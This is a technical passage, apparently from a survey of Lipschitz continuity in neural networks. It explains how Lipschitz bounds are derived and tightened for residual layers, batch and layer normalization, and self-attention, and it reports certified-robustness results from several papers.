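The positive numbers $q_i$ are trainable. When they are all equal, $T_{ii}$ is the sum of the absolute values in row $i$ of $W^\top W$. Each diagonal entry of $T - W^\top W$ is then at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, so this symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues by the Gershgorin circle theorem. Rescaling by the $q_i$ extends the conclusion to unequal values. Araujo and colleagues call the resulting layer an SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) because the condition on $T$ is a small semidefinite program.

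Separate scales help when the units have very different sizes. For $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, the CPL divides both contributions by 100, so the second unit can change its coordinate by only 2%. The SLL formula gives $T = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, so both units can reflect their coordinates. But the formula is not always better. For three columns of length 1 in the plane, at angles of $-60$, 0 and 60 degrees, $\|W\|^2$ is 1.5, but equal $q_i$ give $T_{ii} = 2$ for every unit, and no choice of the $q_i$ brings all three below 2. This is because the formula takes absolute values, which ignores the partial cancellation between the columns.

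An SLL has almost the same restrictions as a CPL. Its Jacobian is symmetric, and it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The proofs for both layers require an activation that acts on each unit separately with slopes between 0 and 1, so neither layer can use the unit-sorting activations that designers often combine with orthogonal layers.

An error in the published code for SLL invalidated its Lipschitz bound. To avoid division by zero, the code added $10^{-6}$ to $q_i$ in the denominator but not in the numerator. This makes $T$ too small, especially when $q_i$ is tiny. For a layer with a single unit and $q_i = 10^{-6}$, $T$ is half of what it should be, and the layer's slope can reach $-3$. Kai Hu and others found the mistake. Correcting the formula lowered the largest network's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 from 27.3% to 21.5%.

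### Linear branches

If the branch has no activation function, the block is a single linear map, $x + Wx = (I + W)x$. We can then apply power iteration directly to $I + W$ instead of using the sum rule. If $W$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, this gives $\sqrt2$, while the sum rule gives 2. If $W = -I/2$, it gives 0.5 instead of 1.5.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) builds its LiResNet architecture from such blocks. The paper argues that the branches of conventional residual networks and vision transformers may be a poor fit for Lipschitz certification, and calls the linear branch the key ingredient. It reports the first non-trivial certified robustness on ImageNet that does not depend on random sampling. The paper also introduces a new training loss, EMMA, so this result cannot be attributed to the architecture alone.

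The block's branch is linear, so the network needs activation functions between blocks to compute anything nonlinear. For a convolution that preserves the image size and the number of channels, $I + W$ is also a convolution, with 1 added to the central weight from each channel to itself. A plain convolution of the same filter size can therefore compute anything a LiResNet block can. Any advantage has to come from training, where weights near zero leave the features almost unchanged instead of shrinking them toward zero.

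### Invertible residual networks

Generative models sometimes need to run a network backwards. Invertible residual networks, which Behrmann and others introduced in 2019, make this possible by requiring $L(g) < 1$ in every block. Given an output $y = x + g(x)$, we can recover the input by starting with any guess and repeating

$$x \leftarrow y - g(x).$$

If $L(g) = c < 1$, each repetition multiplies the distance from the true input by at most $c$. The distance therefore shrinks towards zero, and only one input can produce a given $y$.

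Under the requirement, a block multiplies every distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. The resulting bound for a deep network is useful only if $c$ is small. For fifty blocks with $c = 0.9$, the product of the upper bounds is $1.9^{50}$, or about $9\times10^{13}$.

An invertible block can't send two different inputs to the same output, so it can't fold space as a CPL does. It also can't turn a small change in the input by 90 degrees or more, because the branch adds a vector shorter than the change. In one dimension, the block therefore always computes an increasing function. A classifier built from these blocks has to discard information in its other layers.

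### Accuracy and trainable depth

Spectral normalization limits exploding gradients, but it can make a layer's smaller singular values tiny, so gradients may still vanish in a deep network. Meunier and colleagues trained CPL networks with up to 1,000 convolutional layers without batch normalization, dropout or gradient clipping. On CIFAR-10 with 30 channels per layer, the deepest networks took a few epochs (passes through the training data) to start improving and were no more accurate than shallower ones.

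The four sizes of CPL network that Meunier and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern. The certified columns give certified robust accuracy at radii of 36/255 and 108/255.

| Layers | Accuracy on clean images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 75.6% | 62.3% | 32.2% | 22 |
| 40 | 76.8% | 63.3% | 32.5% | 40 |
| 105 | 77.7% | 63.9% | 32.9% | 93 |
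| 135 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% | 163 |

The largest network had five times as many layers as the smallest. Its accuracy was 2.9 points higher on clean inputs but only 0.8 points higher at the larger radius. It was also wider, so the extra depth may not explain even these gains.

To measure how much the constraint lowers accuracy, Meunier and colleagues replaced the step size $2/\|W\|^2$ with a fixed number, which removes the guarantee. Clean accuracy was 78.5% with a step of 0.01 and 85.1% with a step of 1. Under an attack of size 0.14, accuracy was between 61% and 63% for all three step sizes they tried. The 135-layer CPL network has a provable accuracy of 64.4% at that distance, so the extra clean accuracy seems to come from images whose classification a small perturbation can still change.

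On CIFAR-10, the largest CPL network had slightly higher certified accuracy than two networks with orthogonal layers. Smaller CPL networks did much better than those two under a ten-step gradient attack, by more than 10 points at a perturbation size of 0.8. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the CPL networks' true Lipschitz constants are below their bound of 1, which would make the certified radii too small. That explanation fits the examples in which a CPL erases a direction, but Meunier and colleagues did not measure the true constants, and a ten-step attack can also miss adversarial examples.

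SLL certifies many more images than CPL at larger radii, but we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the matrix $T$. With the corrected code, the SLL network of the same depth and width certifies 47.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.42, against 33.0% for CPL, although its clean accuracy is 73.2% instead of 78.5%. Araujo and colleagues also trained SLL for 1,000 epochs instead of 200 and used a different loss, with an offset that trades clean accuracy for larger margins.

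Kuang and colleagues compared the layers on MNIST, giving every method the same Lipschitz bound at each of ten values between 10 and 100. CPL reached a lower training loss than SLL at every bound, and the lowest of the six methods at bounds up to 16.7. This suggests that the extra freedom in $T$ matters less than the training procedure, although MNIST is too easy to settle the question. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound.

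The same experiment gives some evidence that the skip connection itself helps. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) scale a plain linear layer with the same row sums that SLL uses when all its $q_i$ are equal. Their training loss was 42 times that of SLL at a bound of 10 and 2.3 times at a bound of 100.

Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 under a learned distance measure. With 128 numbers per image, CPL and SLL both had a reconstruction error of 4.27, compared with 5.11 for AOL. But principal component analysis, the best linear method under Euclidean distance, had an error of 4.29, so the nonlinear residual layers barely improved on a linear projection. A network with normalized linear layers and an activation that sorts pairs of units also reached 4.27 without skip connections.

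## Batch normalization and layer normalization

Normalization layers shift and rescale a network's features to keep a standard mean and spread during training. Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, measures the mean and spread over many examples. Layer normalization, common in transformers, measures them over the features of a single example. Both divide by the spread, so they become steep where the spread is small. Each normalization layer also adds a factor to the product bound.

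### Batch normalization during and after training

Batch normalization treats each feature separately, or each channel in a convolutional network. It computes

$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the feature's mean and variance. The network learns $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$, and the small constant $\epsilon$, often $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero.

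After training, the mean and variance are fixed numbers, usually running averages from the training data. The layer is then a diagonal matrix plus a constant, and Tsuzuku and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as

$$\max_i \frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}.$$

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found batch normalization Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in trained residual networks, and 95% of the channels had a constant above 1. Fifty layers with a constant of only 2 would multiply the product bound by about $10^{15}$, so batch normalization probably accounts for a good part of the very large product for ResNet50.

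During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch, so each output depends on every example in it. For a batch of two examples whose values for some feature are 3 and 5, with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are $-1$ and 1. Raising the 3 to 4.9 changes neither output, but raising it to 5.1 swaps them. Lowering the 5 to 2 instead also swaps them, so the first example's output changes from $-1$ to 1 even though its input is still 3.

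A Lipschitz constant for one example therefore makes no sense when the network uses batch statistics. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, cover this case only by treating the whole batch as a single input. A certificate for one image needs the fixed statistics, because with batch statistics, other images in the batch could change a deployed classifier's prediction even if the certified image stayed the same.

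### Merging the scale into the linear layer

Suppose a linear layer $W = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$ feeds into a batch normalization layer that multiplies the two features by 10 and 0.1. Each has spectral norm 10, so their product is 100. But no activation function separates them, so together they are a single linear map:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

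The merged map has norm 1. By the composition rule, merging never makes the bound worse.

This mismatch is common in practice because a row of $W$ with small weights produces a feature with small variance, which batch normalization then multiplies by a large number. Bounding the two layers separately combines the largest row scale with the largest correction, even when they belong to different features.

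Tsuzuku and colleagues find the merged norm by applying power iteration to the two layers jointly. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) does the same without writing out a matrix. If $f(x) = Mx + b$ is the merged map, the gradient of $\frac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$ with respect to $x$ is $M^\top M x$, the product used in each step of power iteration. Automatic differentiation computes this gradient for any convolution, whatever its padding and stride.

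Power iteration works less well when applied to a batch normalization layer by itself. The layer's matrix is diagonal, so the stored vector can get stuck on one coordinate, as in the earlier example with $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the vector at every iteration to avoid this.

### How batch normalization cancels spectral normalization

Multiplying the preceding weights by a positive number multiplies the features' means and standard deviations by the same number, so the output of batch normalization doesn't change, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The same is true when spectral normalization divides the weights by their spectral norm.

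For example, suppose a linear layer has norm 10, its outputs all have standard deviation 5, and it feeds into batch normalization with $\gamma = 1$. Batch normalization multiplies the outputs by 0.2, so the merged norm is 2. Spectral normalization reduces the linear layer's norm to 1 and the standard deviation of its outputs to 0.5. Batch normalization then multiplies by 2, so the merged norm is still 2. A certificate that counted only the linear layer would use a norm of 1 and give a radius twice as large as the bound justifies.

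Batch normalization exactly cancels only a rescaling of the convolution. Clipping or penalizing the large singular values also changes their ratios to the small ones, which batch normalization cannot fully reverse. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues clipped the convolution in a two-layer MNIST network to various limits. Lower limits led to a larger norm in the batch normalization layer, and the merged norm fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every convolution clipped to 1, some merged norms were still much larger than 1. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports, however, that penalizing the convolutions' norms in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 also reduced the merged norm in every layer.

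Tsuzuku and colleagues say this cancellation is why controlling the weights worked poorly on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Under attacks of size 0.5, accuracy was 21.0% with weight decay, 20.4% with a spectral-norm penalty and 17.9% with Parseval regularization. Their training method, which includes batch normalization in the bound, reached 55.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. But the method also enlarges the margins, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from controlling batch normalization.

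### Limiting batch normalization

Gouk and colleagues limit the batch normalization layer separately from the linear layer, by shrinking $\gamma$ whenever its Lipschitz constant exceeds a chosen value. This gives a valid bound but can restrict the network far more than necessary. Suppose $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.1)$ and batch normalization multiplies the features by 1 and 10. The merged map is the identity, which has norm 1. Limiting batch normalization to 1 shrinks its multipliers to 0.1 and 1, so the merged map reduces every input tenfold. Ten such pairs of layers would reduce it by a factor of $10^{10}$.

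Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead limit the norm of each convolution merged with its batch normalization layer. Their method, FastClip, finds the largest singular value and lowers it to the limit without scaling the others, much as spectral hammer does. They clip both the convolutions alone and the merged maps, but leave the batch normalization layers themselves unconstrained. In three layers they plotted, the merged norms approached 1 while the batch normalization norms rose to as much as about 10. Multiplying the separate norms could therefore overstate the norm of a single pair of layers by a factor of up to about 10.

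The comparison of these options uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The network halves the sum of each skip connection and branch, so a 1-Lipschitz branch gives a 1-Lipschitz block. The last two columns show accuracy under a 50-step projected gradient descent attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Control | Clean images | Gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
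| Convolutions clipped, batch normalization free | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Convolutions and batch normalization limited separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| Convolutions and merged maps clipped | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Convolutions clipped, batch normalization removed | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

Clipping the merged maps preserves almost all of the clean accuracy, but separate limits give higher accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Removing batch normalization gives by far the best accuracy under both attacks but lowers clean accuracy by about 3 points. One reason may be that the merged norms were still converging towards 1, since the method needed small, infrequent corrections to remain stable. None of these accuracies under attack is certified.

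### The gain of layer normalization

Layer normalization computes its mean and variance anew for every input, so it never becomes a fixed linear map. Let $x$ have $D$ features, and let $y = Px$ be the result of subtracting their mean from each one. Then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{y}{q}+\beta, \qquad q = \sqrt{\tfrac1D\|y\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The first term under the root is the variance across features. Differentiating the quotient, with every $\gamma_i = 1$, gives the Jacobian

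$$J(x) = \frac1q\left(P-\frac{yy^\top}{Dq^2}\right).$$

Adding the same amount to every feature has no effect, because $P$ removes it. A change along $y$ alters only the spread, and the layer multiplies it by $\epsilon/q^3$, which is close to zero for ordinary inputs. The layer multiplies every change perpendicular to these two directions by $1/q$, which is the largest of the three factors. As the variance goes to zero, $q$ approaches $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. With other scales, the bound is

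$$L(\mathrm{LN}) \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 1$, the Lipschitz bound for layer normalization, $\max_i |\gamma_i|/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, is about 316. This bound is nearly exact for a single layer because, when all $D$ input features are equal, the Jacobian norm is at least $\sqrt{1-1/D}$ times the bound. For 768 features, that is 99.9% of the bound.

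Published bounds are often looser. The bound from Brown and colleagues has an extra factor of 2, because their proof adds the lengths of the two terms in the Jacobian even though one is subtracted from the other. Over 24 layers, this factor alone makes the bound about 17 million times larger. The bound in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) has an extra factor equal to the number of features. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) also proves that layer normalization with a positive $\epsilon$ is Lipschitz, but its bound measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, and the paper describes the bound as loose.

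Even with the sharp bound, 24 layer normalizations contribute a factor of $316^{24}$, or about $10^{60}$. The true Lipschitz constant can be this large. If the 24 layers follow one another directly, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, an input with equal features produces zeros at every layer, which puts all 24 layers at their steepest. However, the composition is this steep only over a tiny distance, because no output can be longer than $\sqrt D$.

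In other networks, the layers cannot all be steep at the same input. Suppose the first of two layer normalizations has a shift $\beta$ whose entries have standard deviation 2. The normalized features have standard deviation at most 1, so the first layer's output, which is their sum with $\beta$, has standard deviation at least 1. The second layer therefore never amplifies a change. The product bound for the two layers is 100,000, but their true Lipschitz constant is at most 316.

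### Variance limits, $\epsilon = 0$ and RMS normalization

The steep region contains only inputs whose features are almost equal. If we know that the variance is at least $v$, the bound improves to

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}.$$

For $\gamma = 1$, this is about 1 if $v = 1$ and about 10 if $v = 0.01$. Over 24 layers, these factors multiply to about 1 and $10^{24}$. A lower limit on the variance has to hold for every input that the certificate covers, so measuring the variance on test images is not enough. For a certificate around one input, we can derive the limit from how far the features can move. A change of length $R$ in the layer's input alters the standard deviation by at most $R/\sqrt D$. With 768 features, a standard deviation of 1 and $R = 1$, the standard deviation stays above 0.96 and the layer multiplies no change by more than 1.04. But $R$ depends on the bound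 for all the earlier layers, and if that bound is too loose, $R$ is too large to guarantee any positive lower limit on the variance.

If $\epsilon = 0$, layer normalization has no finite Lipschitz constant. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the layer's Jacobian grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. With two features, the output is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ depending on which feature is larger, so it jumps where they are equal. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the Lipschitz constant. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it no longer scales features with a small variance up to a standard spread.

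RMS normalization does not subtract the mean. It divides $x$ by $\sqrt{\frac1D\|x\|^2+\epsilon}$, so the derivation above applies with the identity in place of $P$, and the Lipschitz constant is exactly $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\epsilon$. The worst case is now an input close to zero. If every feature equals 1, RMS normalization with $\gamma = 1$ does not amplify small changes to the input, while layer normalization is at its steepest. We now need a lower limit on the mean square of the features, which equals their variance plus the square of their mean. A lower limit on the variance therefore also works for RMS normalization, but a lower limit on the mean square is not enough for layer normalization.

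Layer normalization also cancels a rescaling of the preceding weights, but the global bound doesn't account for this. Dividing those weights by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $\epsilon$ by 100. The product of the two layers' constants falls by a factor of 10, but for features with variance 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the output changes by only about 0.05%. The reduction in the bound comes almost entirely from inputs with nearly equal features.

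### Replacements for normalization layers

The simplest Lipschitz replacement for normalization subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting a fixed mean, as batch normalization does after training, leaves distances unchanged. Subtracting the mean across features is the projection $P$, which has norm 1. Neither version keeps the features at a standard size, so the other layers have to prevent them from growing or vanishing.

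Qi and colleagues use the second version in LipsFormer, a vision transformer whose parts all have finite Lipschitz constants. Their CenterNorm layer is

$$\mathrm{CN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{D}{D-1}\,Px+\beta.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, its Lipschitz constant is $D/(D-1)$. The paper adds this factor to offset the shrinkage from the projection, then treats the constant as 1. With 768 features, 24 such layers multiply the bound by about 1.03. This is harmless in practice, but a certificate should include it. The bound is guaranteed only at the start of training, since $\gamma$ can grow afterwards unless the designer limits it.

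After 100 passes through ImageNet, LipsFormer reached 81.6% accuracy with CenterNorm and 80.3% without any normalization. With layer normalization, it did not converge. Qi and colleagues trained without warmup, the usual initial period of small learning rates, and changed several other parts of the network, so this failure doesn't show that layer normalization is generally unstable. The test measured only training stability and accuracy, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

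Another option is to keep a scale but limit it. Runkel and colleagues describe multiplying the output of a spectrally normalized convolution by a fixed number $K$, or by $K\tanh(s)$ with a trainable $s$, which never exceeds $K$. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) first tried dividing each batch normalization layer by its Lipschitz constant, but the networks tended to diverge or fail to train. It then capped the constant at a value that could differ between layers, so a layer could still amplify its input. The cap keeps the bound finite, but the bound can still be large because a cap of 2 in each of 20 layers allows a factor of about a million.

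Designers can also leave normalization out, as Meunier and colleagues did in their 1,000-layer CPL networks and Newhouse and colleagues did in transformers. How much accuracy this loses depends on the architecture and on how the weights are controlled. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed batch normalization from ResNet-18, clean CIFAR-10 accuracy was 92.1% with FastClip but only 19.8% with the method of Gouk and colleagues, which scales down all the singular values together. The method of Miyato and colleagues also scales them together but kept 88.8%, probably because it uses the norm of the reshaped kernel, which underestimates the norm of the convolution and so permits steeper layers. Without batch normalization, a larger classifier, Deep Layer Aggregation, did little better than random guessing with any of the clipping methods.

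## Self-attention and a transformer with an enforced bound

Layer normalization can have a very large Lipschitz constant, but the constant is finite when $\epsilon$ is positive. Self-attention has no finite constant unless its inputs are bounded, so multiplying the layers' global constants gives an infinite bound for a standard transformer. To get a finite bound, researchers have either replaced attention with a Lipschitz substitute or bounded its inputs.

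### One attention head

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, with one vector for each token. An attention head turns every token vector $x_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i = W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i = W_Vx_i$. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{l=1}^n\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt d)}.$$

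Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The scores $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d$ measure how well a query matches each key, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. A layer usually has several heads and combines their outputs with another matrix $W_O$. To measure distances between sequences, we stack each sequence's token vectors into one long vector.

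The problem comes from multiplying terms that depend on the input. Each score is a product of two input-dependent vectors, and the head then multiplies the resulting weights by values that also depend on the input. Softmax is not the source, since Luo and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2, correcting the value of 1 in earlier work.

Three tokens with a single entry each are enough to show the effect. Let the tokens be $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and let every weight equal 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three values, which is 0. If the first token moves slightly to $t$, its scores for the other two become $ts$ and $-ts$, and the average shifts towards $s$. The derivative of the first output in the first token is

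$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac13 + \frac{2s^2}{3}.$$

The first term is the weight on the first token's own value, and the second is the variance of the three tokens. The variance grows with the square of $s$, because $s$ determines both how fast the scores separate and how far apart the values are. The derivative is 67 at $s = 10$ and about 6,667 at $s = 100$, and it keeps growing with $s$, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every $s$.

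The output changes steeply only over a short range of inputs. With $s = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to 5.76. The output is an average of the tokens, so it stays between $-10$ and 10 as long as the first token does.

In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove more generally that dot-product attention with any number of heads is not Lipschitz in any $p$-norm, including the Euclidean norm, as long as its weight matrices are nonzero. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not change this. The proof sets one token to zero, as in the example, and lets the spread of the others grow. They also searched numerically for inputs with a large Jacobian norm, and the norm kept growing.

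### Attention based on distances

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

They also require $W_Q = W_K$. A token's query then equals its own key, so its score for itself is always zero, the highest possible. Tokens far away get exponentially small weights and can no longer pull the average strongly. For the tokens $0$, $s$ and $-s$ with unit weights, the derivative of the first output in the first token is

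$$\frac{1+4s^2e^{-s^2}}{1+2e^{-s^2}}.$$

This never exceeds 1.65, and at $s = 10$ it is 1 to many decimal places.

Without the requirement $W_Q = W_K$, the distances alone do not make the layer Lipschitz. Suppose the query weight is 2, the key weight is 1 and the tokens are 20, 50 and 30. The first query is 40, which is 20 away from its own key but only 10 away from each of the other two. The head therefore divides almost all the weight equally between 50 and 30, and a small change in the first token shifts much of that weight to one of them. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is about 400. If we multiply all the tokens by the same number, the derivative grows with the square of that number.

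Kim and colleagues prove a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs if the query and key matrices are equal and each head includes an extra multiplication by $W_QW_Q^\top/\sqrt d$. When changes are measured in Euclidean distance, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt n\,\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With one head, one-dimensional tokens and unit weights, the bound is 4.9 for three tokens and about 590 for a thousand.

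To test how tight a similar bound is for the largest change in any coordinate, they maximized the Jacobian norm from 50 random starting points, using sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens. The largest norms they found stayed below the bound but grew with $\log n$ at nearly the same rate. The bound's growth rate therefore seems right, but its constant factor may be too large. They searched only over tokens with a single entry and may have missed the inputs with the largest norms.

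Kim and colleagues compared dot-product and distance-based attention in language models that predict the next character of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Changing from dot products to distances barely affected the test loss, and making the query and key matrices equal raised it a little. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which made it 1-Lipschitz when changes are measured by their largest coordinate, raised the loss more at a given depth. With two layers and a fixed learning rate, the loss was 1.061 for dot products, 1.168 for distances with equal matrices, and 1.246 after the division.

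Adding layers closed most of the gap. The best losses, in the same order, were 1.017 with 8 layers, 1.008 with 12 and 1.029 with 16. At this learning rate, the dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both Lipschitz versions still trained at 18. Kim and colleagues wanted attention for invertible residual networks, so they bounded only the attention branch and left layer normalization outside the bound. These models do not have a small bound from input to output.

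### Tokens of limited length

Dot-product attention does have a finite constant if every token vector has length at most $R$. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the constant for one head is then at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt d}.$$

When $R$ is large, this bound grows in proportion to $R^2\sqrt n$. For three tokens of length at most 10 with unit weights, it is 624. The example above has slope 67, so the bound is at most about nine times the true constant on this set.

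The factor $\sqrt n$ arises because many outputs can depend on the same token. If every position puts all its attention weight on the first token, moving that token by $\delta$ moves all $n$ outputs by $\delta$, so the stacked output changes by $\sqrt n\,\delta$. If instead all the tokens are equal and $W_V$ is the identity, the Jacobian norm is 1 at any sequence length.

Castin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. When $W_V$ is the identity, the constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ for all sequences up to a length that grows exponentially with $R^2$. They found that for the language models BERT and GPT-2, this limit is far beyond any practical sequence length, so the worst-case constant does grow with $\sqrt n$. But the lower bound lacks the upper bound's factor of $R^2$. They close this gap only for sequences near the exponential limit, so for ordinary lengths the true constant could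 still be far below the upper bound.

A second upper bound does not depend on the number of tokens at all:

$$\|W_V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With unit norms and $R = 1$, this bound is 29.6, which is smaller than the first bound for sequences of more than 58 tokens. With $R = 10$, it is about $10^{89}$. Dividing attention by this bound would make it 1-Lipschitz at every sequence length, but Castin and colleagues point out that the layer would lose most of its expressive power on short sequences.

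In a standard transformer, the normalization layers already limit $R$. RMS normalization without a learned scale limits each token's length to $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of features. BERT and GPT-2 have 768 features, so their limit would be 27.7. For 100 such tokens and a head with $\|A\| = \|W_V\| = 1$, the first bound is about 27,000. Twelve layers with one such head each would contribute a factor of about $10^{53}$, before counting the gain of the normalization layers themselves. Using several heads per layer raises the bound further, because the known bound sums the heads' constants.

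Brown and colleagues use these results to prove that a transformer has a finite product bound if the sequence length, the attention mask and the range of the inputs are all fixed. Their theorem does not give a value for the bound.

### What happens on real text

Castin and colleagues used power iteration to measure Jacobian norms in attention layers of BERT and GPT-2. They fed the models passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles, with 10 sequences for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. The norms grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. At that rate they would double between 6 and 96 tokens, while at the worst-case rate they would quadruple.

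Castin and colleagues then built sequences in which one token points along an eigenvector of $A$ and all the others are identical to each other, either half as long as the first or pointing the opposite way. The norms now grew as $\sqrt n$. For BERT, these tokens were about as long as those from real text. For a GPT-2 with random weights, they had to use a length of 100 instead of the 27.7 measured on text.

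The constructed tokens went straight into the attention layer. Nobody has shown that any text would lead the earlier layers to produce them, so the constant on reachable inputs may be smaller. Even on real text, the norm in the trained GPT-2 sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer passages also produced token vectors of larger magnitude.

Many language models use masked attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The theorem's bound for this case has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$, which roughly halves the bound when $R$ is large.

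A certificate for one input needs a bound only near that input, where attention can be much flatter than in the worst case. In the example with tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$, changing the first token from 0 to 1 lowers its derivative from 67 to 0.009, because nearly all the weight moves to the second token. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews explicit local bounds for single-head and multi-head attention. These bounds are finite, unlike the global Lipschitz constant, but they still grow with the sequence length and the size of the input.

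### Cosine attention and smaller scores

LipsFormer, the vision transformer by Qi and colleagues, computes attention scores as the cosine of the angle between query and key, multiplied by a constant $\tau$. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so tokens far from the origin cannot produce large scores. Qi and colleagues prove that this attention is Lipschitz if the weight matrices have bounded norms and a small positive $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Unlike distance-based attention, it does not need equal query and key matrices.

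The steepness now comes from tokens near zero, where a tiny change can reverse a vector's direction. Like the bound for layer normalization, this bound contains a factor of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. It also contains a factor of $N(N-1)$, where Newhouse and colleagues take $N = 128$, the dimension of a head. With $\tau = 12$, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound for a single attention layer is about 390 million. Newhouse and colleagues also note that the official LipsFormer code sets $\epsilon$ to zero, which may leave the model without a finite bound.

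Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but, following Large and others, divide it by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. They measure a token by its root mean square (RMS) norm and a sequence by its largest token norm. Under this sequence norm, changing one token that every position attends to no longer produces a factor of $\sqrt n$. If all queries, keys and values have norm at most 1, the head's output is a 1-Lipschitz function of them.

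For larger vectors, they prove the bound

$$\max\!\big(1,\ \|v\|\cdot\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big),$$

where each norm is the largest over the sequence, and the size of a change is the sum of the changes in the queries, keys and values. A change in the values passes through an average, so it cannot grow. A change in the queries alters the weights at a rate of at most $\|k\|$, and the altered weights then multiply values of norm up to $\|v\|$. The same argument applies to the keys. If all the norms are 10, the bound is 100, which is the quadratic growth of the three-token example again.

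Keeping the norms at 1 limits how strongly a head can favor one token. The dot product of two vectors with RMS norm 1 is at most $d$ in absolute value, so dividing by $d$ keeps every score between $-1$ and 1. For the same query, no attention weight can then be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times another. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a head can put at most about 0.7% of its weight on a single token. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ instead, with $d = 128$, allows scores up to 11.3, enough to put nearly all the weight on one token.

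### How the bound adds up in a 145-million-parameter model

Newhouse and colleagues built a language model with 145 million parameters from these parts. It alternates 12 attention blocks with 12 small fully connected networks, called MLP blocks. It has no layer normalization, and each of its 24 residual connections is a weighted average that gives the new block's output a weight of 1/24. After every training step, they cap the norm of each weight matrix at a chosen value. They compute the bound in two stages.

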